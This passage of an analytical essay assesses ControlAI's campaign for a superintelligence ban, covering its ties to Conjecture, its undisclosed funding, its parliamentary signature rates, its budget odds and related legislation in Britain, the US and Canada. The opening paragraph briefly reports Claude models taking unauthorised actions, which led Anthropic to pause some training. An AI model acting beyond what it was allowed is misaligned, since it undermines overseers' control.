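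Miotti ended by predicting that "little will change in terms of actions" and that the companies would continue at full speed. Events have partly contradicted him. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that after Claude models took unauthorised actions that summer, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI paused some of its own work over safety concerns. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

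Anthropic did this nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause and argued against making such commitments alone. ControlAI could fairly answer that a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally to build the next one. Neither company has given up on automating AI research, the path to superintelligence that Miotti warned about.

### Conjecture and its people

Critics of ControlAI point out that its leaders come from an AI company. Leahy, Alfour and Sid Black founded Conjecture, a for-profit company in London, to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to EA Forum's *Conjecture* (2022), the company's founders and early staff mostly came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built large language models and released them openly. Leahy had also co-founded EleutherAI, whose GPT-J model was the largest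 open model of its kind when it came out in 2021.

Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. They included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX later collapsed. By mid-2023 the company had at least 22 employees. It studied the inner workings of language models and sold Verbalize, an automatic transcription tool. Its main research programme had become "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI with limited abilities that reasons in human-like steps.

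People from Conjecture launched and ran ControlAI in October 2023. Miotti had worked on policy at Conjecture, Alfour co-founded both organisations, and Leahy advised ControlAI while running Conjecture. In a March 2026 retrospective, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI.

For more than two years, some of the people campaigning for legal limits on the biggest AI developers also had a stake in Conjecture, a much smaller AI company. If governments had stopped those developers from scaling, investors and customers might have taken more interest in Conjecture's deliberately limited systems. That is a conflict of interest, whether or not it influenced anyone.

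There is little sign that ControlAI's campaign was designed to benefit Conjecture. A ban on superintelligence would bind Conjecture too, and critics have not identified any ControlAI policy that favoured the company. If the campaign was meant to help Conjecture commercially, it failed, because the company is closing while the campaign grows. Alfour also disclosed his roles at both organisations to Canadian MPs in December 2025. Conjecture's closure should mostly remove the financial conflict, but the same few people still lead the campaign, so doubts about their conduct at Conjecture remain relevant.

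### The 2023 critique of Conjecture

In June 2023 anonymous authors who described themselves as experienced in AI safety published a long critique of Conjecture. Much of it is about the quality of Conjecture's research, its rapid hiring, and the difficulty of serving both profit and safety. Those complaints don't apply to ControlAI, a campaign group that does no technical research and has no investors.

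The complaints about honesty are more relevant. The critique alleged that Leahy told people whatever they would find most compelling. One safety researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors Conjecture was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety. The critique also alleged that Conjecture presented itself to government as more respected among safety researchers than it was, and that its outreach was losing the goodwill of policymakers. It expressed concern that Leahy's alarmist style, including his talk of "god-like" AI, would make extinction risk seem less credible.

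The critique also cited his mistakes and reversals. In 2019, as a student, he claimed to have replicated OpenAI's GPT-2, but his version was weaker than the smallest of the original models. He later admitted the errors publicly. He also changed his mind more than once about whether to release large models. The critique blamed EleutherAI for helping to create Stability AI, another company in the race, but still held that Conjecture had added far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

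Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point, saying that vague references to private conversations made a proper reply impossible. It also said that a disagreement about strategy had turned into an attack on its reputation, and offered to debate anyone publicly. The authors softened their tone in places but stood by their claims, and said that over 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions. The allegations about policymakers, however, came from confidential sources. One reader, who had met Leahy only once, pointed out that the authors, their sources and the policymakers were all anonymous, so outsiders could not judge whether the allegations were true.

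ControlAI's later success with British lawmakers suggests that its leaders did not ruin their reputation in Parliament, although a list of supporters leaves out anyone they put off. The concern that ControlAI is imprecise is better supported. It misquoted Amodei, misdescribed Anthropic's emergency clause and cut Clark's answers short, and anyone can check those errors against the originals.

Conjecture's reply also shows that its leaders had settled on their present goal at least four months before ControlAI launched. It argued that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it.

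### Who funds ControlAI

ControlAI does not appear to publish a list of its donors. Neither a British company limited by guarantee nor an American 501(c)(4) generally has to name them publicly, so outsiders cannot tell whether Conjecture or its investors helped pay for the early campaigns, or whether any donors have other interests in holding back the leading AI companies. This secrecy is legal and common among campaign groups, but it is awkward for one that tells lawmakers to look past what AI companies say about themselves. It would be more awkward if ControlAI raised the $50 million a year it is seeking, because a few large donors could then have a good deal of influence over such a small group.

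## Can the campaign succeed, and does it harm other safety work?

Before ControlAI began briefing lawmakers about extinction, AI policy experts warned it not to. They thought the subject lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming eccentric, and some recommended talking about current issues instead. Part of the worry was that politicians who came to associate AI safety with doom and bans might stop listening to researchers who wanted more modest measures, such as tests of new models.

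Alfour argues in his February 2026 essay, *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, that British lawmakers have proved these experts wrong. By then ControlAI had briefed more than 150 of them, and 112 had signed its statement. The experts thought lawmakers needed careful persuasion, he says, when most lawmakers had simply never heard about the problem. He also accuses government AI institutes, model evaluators and moderate policy groups of deliberately avoiding the subject of extinction. One of his examples is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies advanced models and left extinction out of its report on AI trends.

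One critic replied in the comments that the evidence was underwhelming. Only 35 of the signatories were MPs, and the number of briefings measured how much work ControlAI had done rather than what it had achieved. The House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence, but it has little power and debates five to ten subjects every working day. The critic would have been more impressed if many of the lawmakers had made AI takeover one of their core issues.

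The critic also objected to the essay's moral tone, which the critic read as treating people in company safety teams, evaluation groups and AISI as corrupt for not following ControlAI's method, without showing that it worked better than theirs. Alfour answered that he was claiming only that lawmakers had listened when experts had said they would not. He also told the critic to stop making "errors at basic reading comprehension", and another commenter reminded Alfour that his critics were allies. The head of CeSIA, a French group that does similar awareness work, was impressed by ControlAI's results.

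Alfour is right that politicians can bear to hear about extinction. Almost half of the lawmakers whom ControlAI asks in person agree to sign a text that mentions it. But most signatories have done nothing beyond signing, and there is not enough evidence to tell whether ControlAI's approach is better than incremental safety work.

There is also little sign that ControlAI's frankness has made politicians less willing to listen to other safety researchers. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the prime minister's appearance before senior MPs on 30 November in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read aloud from a letter he had just received, in which AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. After almost two years of ControlAI's campaign, the prime minister was still listening to the institute, which had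 gained his attention through the cautious approach that Alfour criticises.

### How the signature count compares

In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author published the fullest test of ControlAI's record, a comparison with eight other British campaigns. They conclude that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest in recent British politics. The comparison is not fully independent, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which has ties to ControlAI, and ControlAI supplied some of the data.

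ControlAI gathered 125 parliamentarians in 16 months, or 7.8 a month. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that the comparison treats as the closest equivalent, managed about 3.7. But MPs have most of the power, and only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs. Counting MPs alone changes the ranking:

| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament | Commitment asked, as lgonza rates it |
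|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 | about 3 | High |
| Zero Hour | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 | 1–2 | High |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 | Moderate |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 | Moderate to high |

The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, recruited MPs two and a half times as fast as ControlAI. Staffing explains only some of the gap. ControlAI recruited about one MP a month for each member of staff, and the People's Pledge recruited between 1.5 and 2.4, though ControlAI's staff were also recruiting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Some campaigns were much slower. The Conservative Environment Network had been going for 15 years and peaked at just over 130 MPs, all from one party.

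The commitment ratings are too generous to ControlAI. On lgonza's scale, high commitment means something like publicly backing specific legislation at some risk to a politician's career. ControlAI's British statement names no bill and asks the government to keep a promise it has already made. The People's Pledge gets only a moderate rating, even though 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for an EU referendum in October 2011.

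ControlAI's better defence is that it started with an obscure subject. Polls showed 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, much of the press was sympathetic, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. All the other campaigns were also well known and fairly successful, so they are a demanding standard. ControlAI's pace with MPs was ordinary for a successful campaign, which is a good result for a few people with an unfamiliar cause.

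ControlAI had little direct contact with ministers, who would have to negotiate a ban. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza points out that ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, so the comparison is not a fair one.

### A 10% chance for $50 million a year

In April 2026, Miotti and colleagues estimated that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They called the $50 million figure very rough and said it could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million.

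ControlAI's fundraising plan was originally titled "$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI". A reader called this clickbait because the only support for the number was a footnote saying the probabilities came "mostly" from "gut feeling". Nothing in the plan explained why $500 million would buy a 30% chance rather than 3% or 0.3%. Another reader asked what record of accurate forecasts would justify trusting the authors. Others found these objections strange because people who write about AI risk constantly put numbers on their intuitions, and being good at forecasting is different from being good at running a nonprofit.

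The authors explained that two of them had guessed independently and reached similar numbers. One first estimated the chance of passing each major barrier, given success at the ones before. He worried that he could push the answer as low as he liked by adding more barriers, so he returned to an intuitive guess, which was now somewhat lower than it would have been at the start. The authors kept the estimate in the text but changed the title to *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, and the reader who had complained withdrew the objection.

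The footnote lists six barriers:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows extremely fast.
2. Its cautious estimates, such as how many people an advertising dollar reaches, turn out to be right.
3. The approach works at $50 million a year, and donors keep paying if a ban takes longer than a year.
4. Extinction risk becomes one of the ten most prominent issues in the US and two or three other major countries.
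5. Governments that champion a ban understand the problem well enough to act effectively.
6. The US, China and other major powers join a ban, or the countries that do join are strong enough to deter the rest.

For an overall chance of 10%, ControlAI would need an average chance of about 68% of passing each of the six barriers, because 0.68^6 is roughly 0.1. The 30% estimate requires about 82%. If the chance of passing each barrier were 50%, the overall chance would be 1.6%.

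Some barriers are harder than others. If ControlAI had an 80% chance at each of the first five, it would still need about a 30% chance at the last, which requires either an agreement between the US and China or a coalition able to restrain them. The fourth also looks difficult. ControlAI would spend $16 million of the $50 million on advertising, and by its own cautious estimates each American adult would see about three ads. The authors think people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. ControlAI could instead show about 30 ads each to a tenth of adults, but the rest would then have to learn about the risk of extinction elsewhere.

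None of this proves 10% is wrong. A donor who believes superintelligence will probably kill everyone might reasonably pay for a 1% chance of stopping it. But a donor choosing between ControlAI and another group should give the estimate very little weight, since a small change to any of the six guesses would alter it considerably.

### Does anyone gain from a race?

Miotti and colleagues think a relatively small budget could succeed because almost nobody wants to die. Most political campaigns are expensive because two sides spend money to cancel each other out. Campaigns over abortion in the US cost about $400 million in 2024. Extinction would kill rich and poor, left and right, Americans and Chinese, so they expect the issue to be nonpartisan and countries' interests to align. When a reader asked whether AI companies would lobby harder in response, they answered that the companies already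 spend hundreds of millions of dollars. ControlAI could grow a hundredfold, but the companies would need at least $10 billion to match that growth.

This argument works only on people who accept that the risk is serious. Someone who expects superintelligence to be safe, or thinks a rival will build it anyway, has much to gain from building it early.

Another reader feared that the warnings would backfire. The reader argued that powerful people had responded to earlier warnings by building the technology. Elon Musk's fear of AI led him to start OpenAI, and Anthropic came out of similar concerns. In the reader's view, politicians want power, so if campaigners convince them that AI could be a superweapon, they will race to develop it for military and social control. The reader thought an anti-AI movement could do good only by siding with the public against the elites and being ready to overrule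 them.

One of the plan's authors replied that the founders of AI companies had continued the work they already did. Sam Altman, an entrepreneur, started a company, and Dario Amodei, an AI researcher, researched AI. The same author argued that governments spread decisions among many more people, which should favour caution, and that an AI that escapes control gives no lasting power to whoever built it.

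The reply depends on politicians accepting both that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and that it would be uncontrollable. A leader who accepts the first claim but doubts the second has a strong incentive to race to build it. By talking specifically about extinction, ControlAI makes this misunderstanding less likely, but it can't ensure that politicians remember both claims.

Another defender of the campaign thought weighing individual benefits and harms was pointless, because everyone will die without a global ban and a ban requires mass awareness. That makes sense for someone nearly certain of the premise. If the danger is real but far from certain, a campaign that accidentally sped up the race could leave people worse off. A more moderate supporter conceded that warnings might backfire, but expected little extra harm because so many powerful people already know about AI.

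### Can anyone but the United States lead?

A sympathetic reader thought ControlAI should put at least 90% of its growth into the US. The reader said that Congress mostly derides the EU's AI Act and that American voters ignore what happens abroad unless there is a war, so a ban would have to start in Washington.

Miotti agreed that the US matters most. The plan gives it 60% of advertising and the largest team of policy staff, with about 18 people briefing Congress. But he argued that two or three highly motivated middle powers could make a lot of progress towards a ban by setting an example and starting negotiations, which the US might later take over. The reader called this a decent "Plan C".

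The middle powers could certainly start talks, but finishing them would be far harder. The leading AI companies are American, and ControlAI's own sixth barrier requires either American membership or a coalition strong enough to deter outsiders. ControlAI's record also does not yet match its priorities. It has had only one or two people working on Congress, and its measurable successes are in Britain and Canada.

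### What Parliament has done

ControlAI's supporters first raised superintelligence in the Lords. On 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and champion an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary debates. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

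On 18 March, Alex Sobel and 11 other MPs from three parties proposed NC12, an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says NC12 could also give superintelligence its first legal definition. The amendment would not ban anything, and the Commons had not considered it by early May.

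Sobel's next attempt, on 8 September, was much more ambitious. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, to introduce a bill prohibiting "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" in Britain. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among others. The letter is better evidence for ControlAI than ControlAI's own statement, because those who signed the letter explicitly endorsed a ban.

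The government refused to back a ban, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were instead exploring narrower measures on national security. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills seldom become law, so without government support the bill had very poor prospects. Sobel had a more limited aim, writing in July that the effort would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

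The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. MPs seem not to have debated it that day, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to ask for limits on "runaway machine intelligence" and for binding rules on the most powerful systems, which ControlAI also requests in its British statement.

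Ministers began to take the threat seriously that autumn but did not adopt ControlAI's proposal. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later, the government responded more cautiously to a peer's question about international rules for superintelligence, saying that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

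On 30 November Burnham went further and called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His line was that humans must always keep control of AI systems. This is a principle rather than a prohibition, so a company could promise to respect it while continuing to build more powerful systems. Still, Burnham responded to a warning about losing control by seeking cooperation rather than announcing a race. This counts a little against the fear that such warnings will backfire, but Britain had little reason to announce a race it has no chance of winning.

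It is hard to know how much of this change ControlAI caused. Byrne says that Burnham took up many of the principles in a report on AI safety that Byrne's committee had published two weeks earlier. AI agents had also broken into government systems in Australia and the US that year. ControlAI helped ensure that some MPs and peers already had a proposal when those events made them look for one.

### The American bill and the Canadian hearings

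In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill that is in some ways stricter than ControlAI's. It would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a new federal department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, whereas ControlAI's definition covers only AI that far exceeds them.

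ControlAI had been briefing Congress for more than a year, but its part in the bill, if any, is unclear. The bill is a success, but it complicates the theory that extinction risk is a nonpartisan issue. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) presents the ban as a cause of the Democratic Party's left wing, and Sanders urged candidates to start talking about it. If the ban becomes a Democratic election issue, it might gain support faster among Democrats but lose support among Republicans.

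Canada is the best evidence that ControlAI can repeat its British results elsewhere. One employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and Miotti and colleagues credit this work with prompting several parliamentary hearings on AI risks. They name eight witnesses who warned of extinction. Three were from ControlAI, and the others included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee. The list leaves out anyone who disagreed. It shows that ControlAI can get its argument heard in a second parliament, but not how many of the Canadians listening were convinced.
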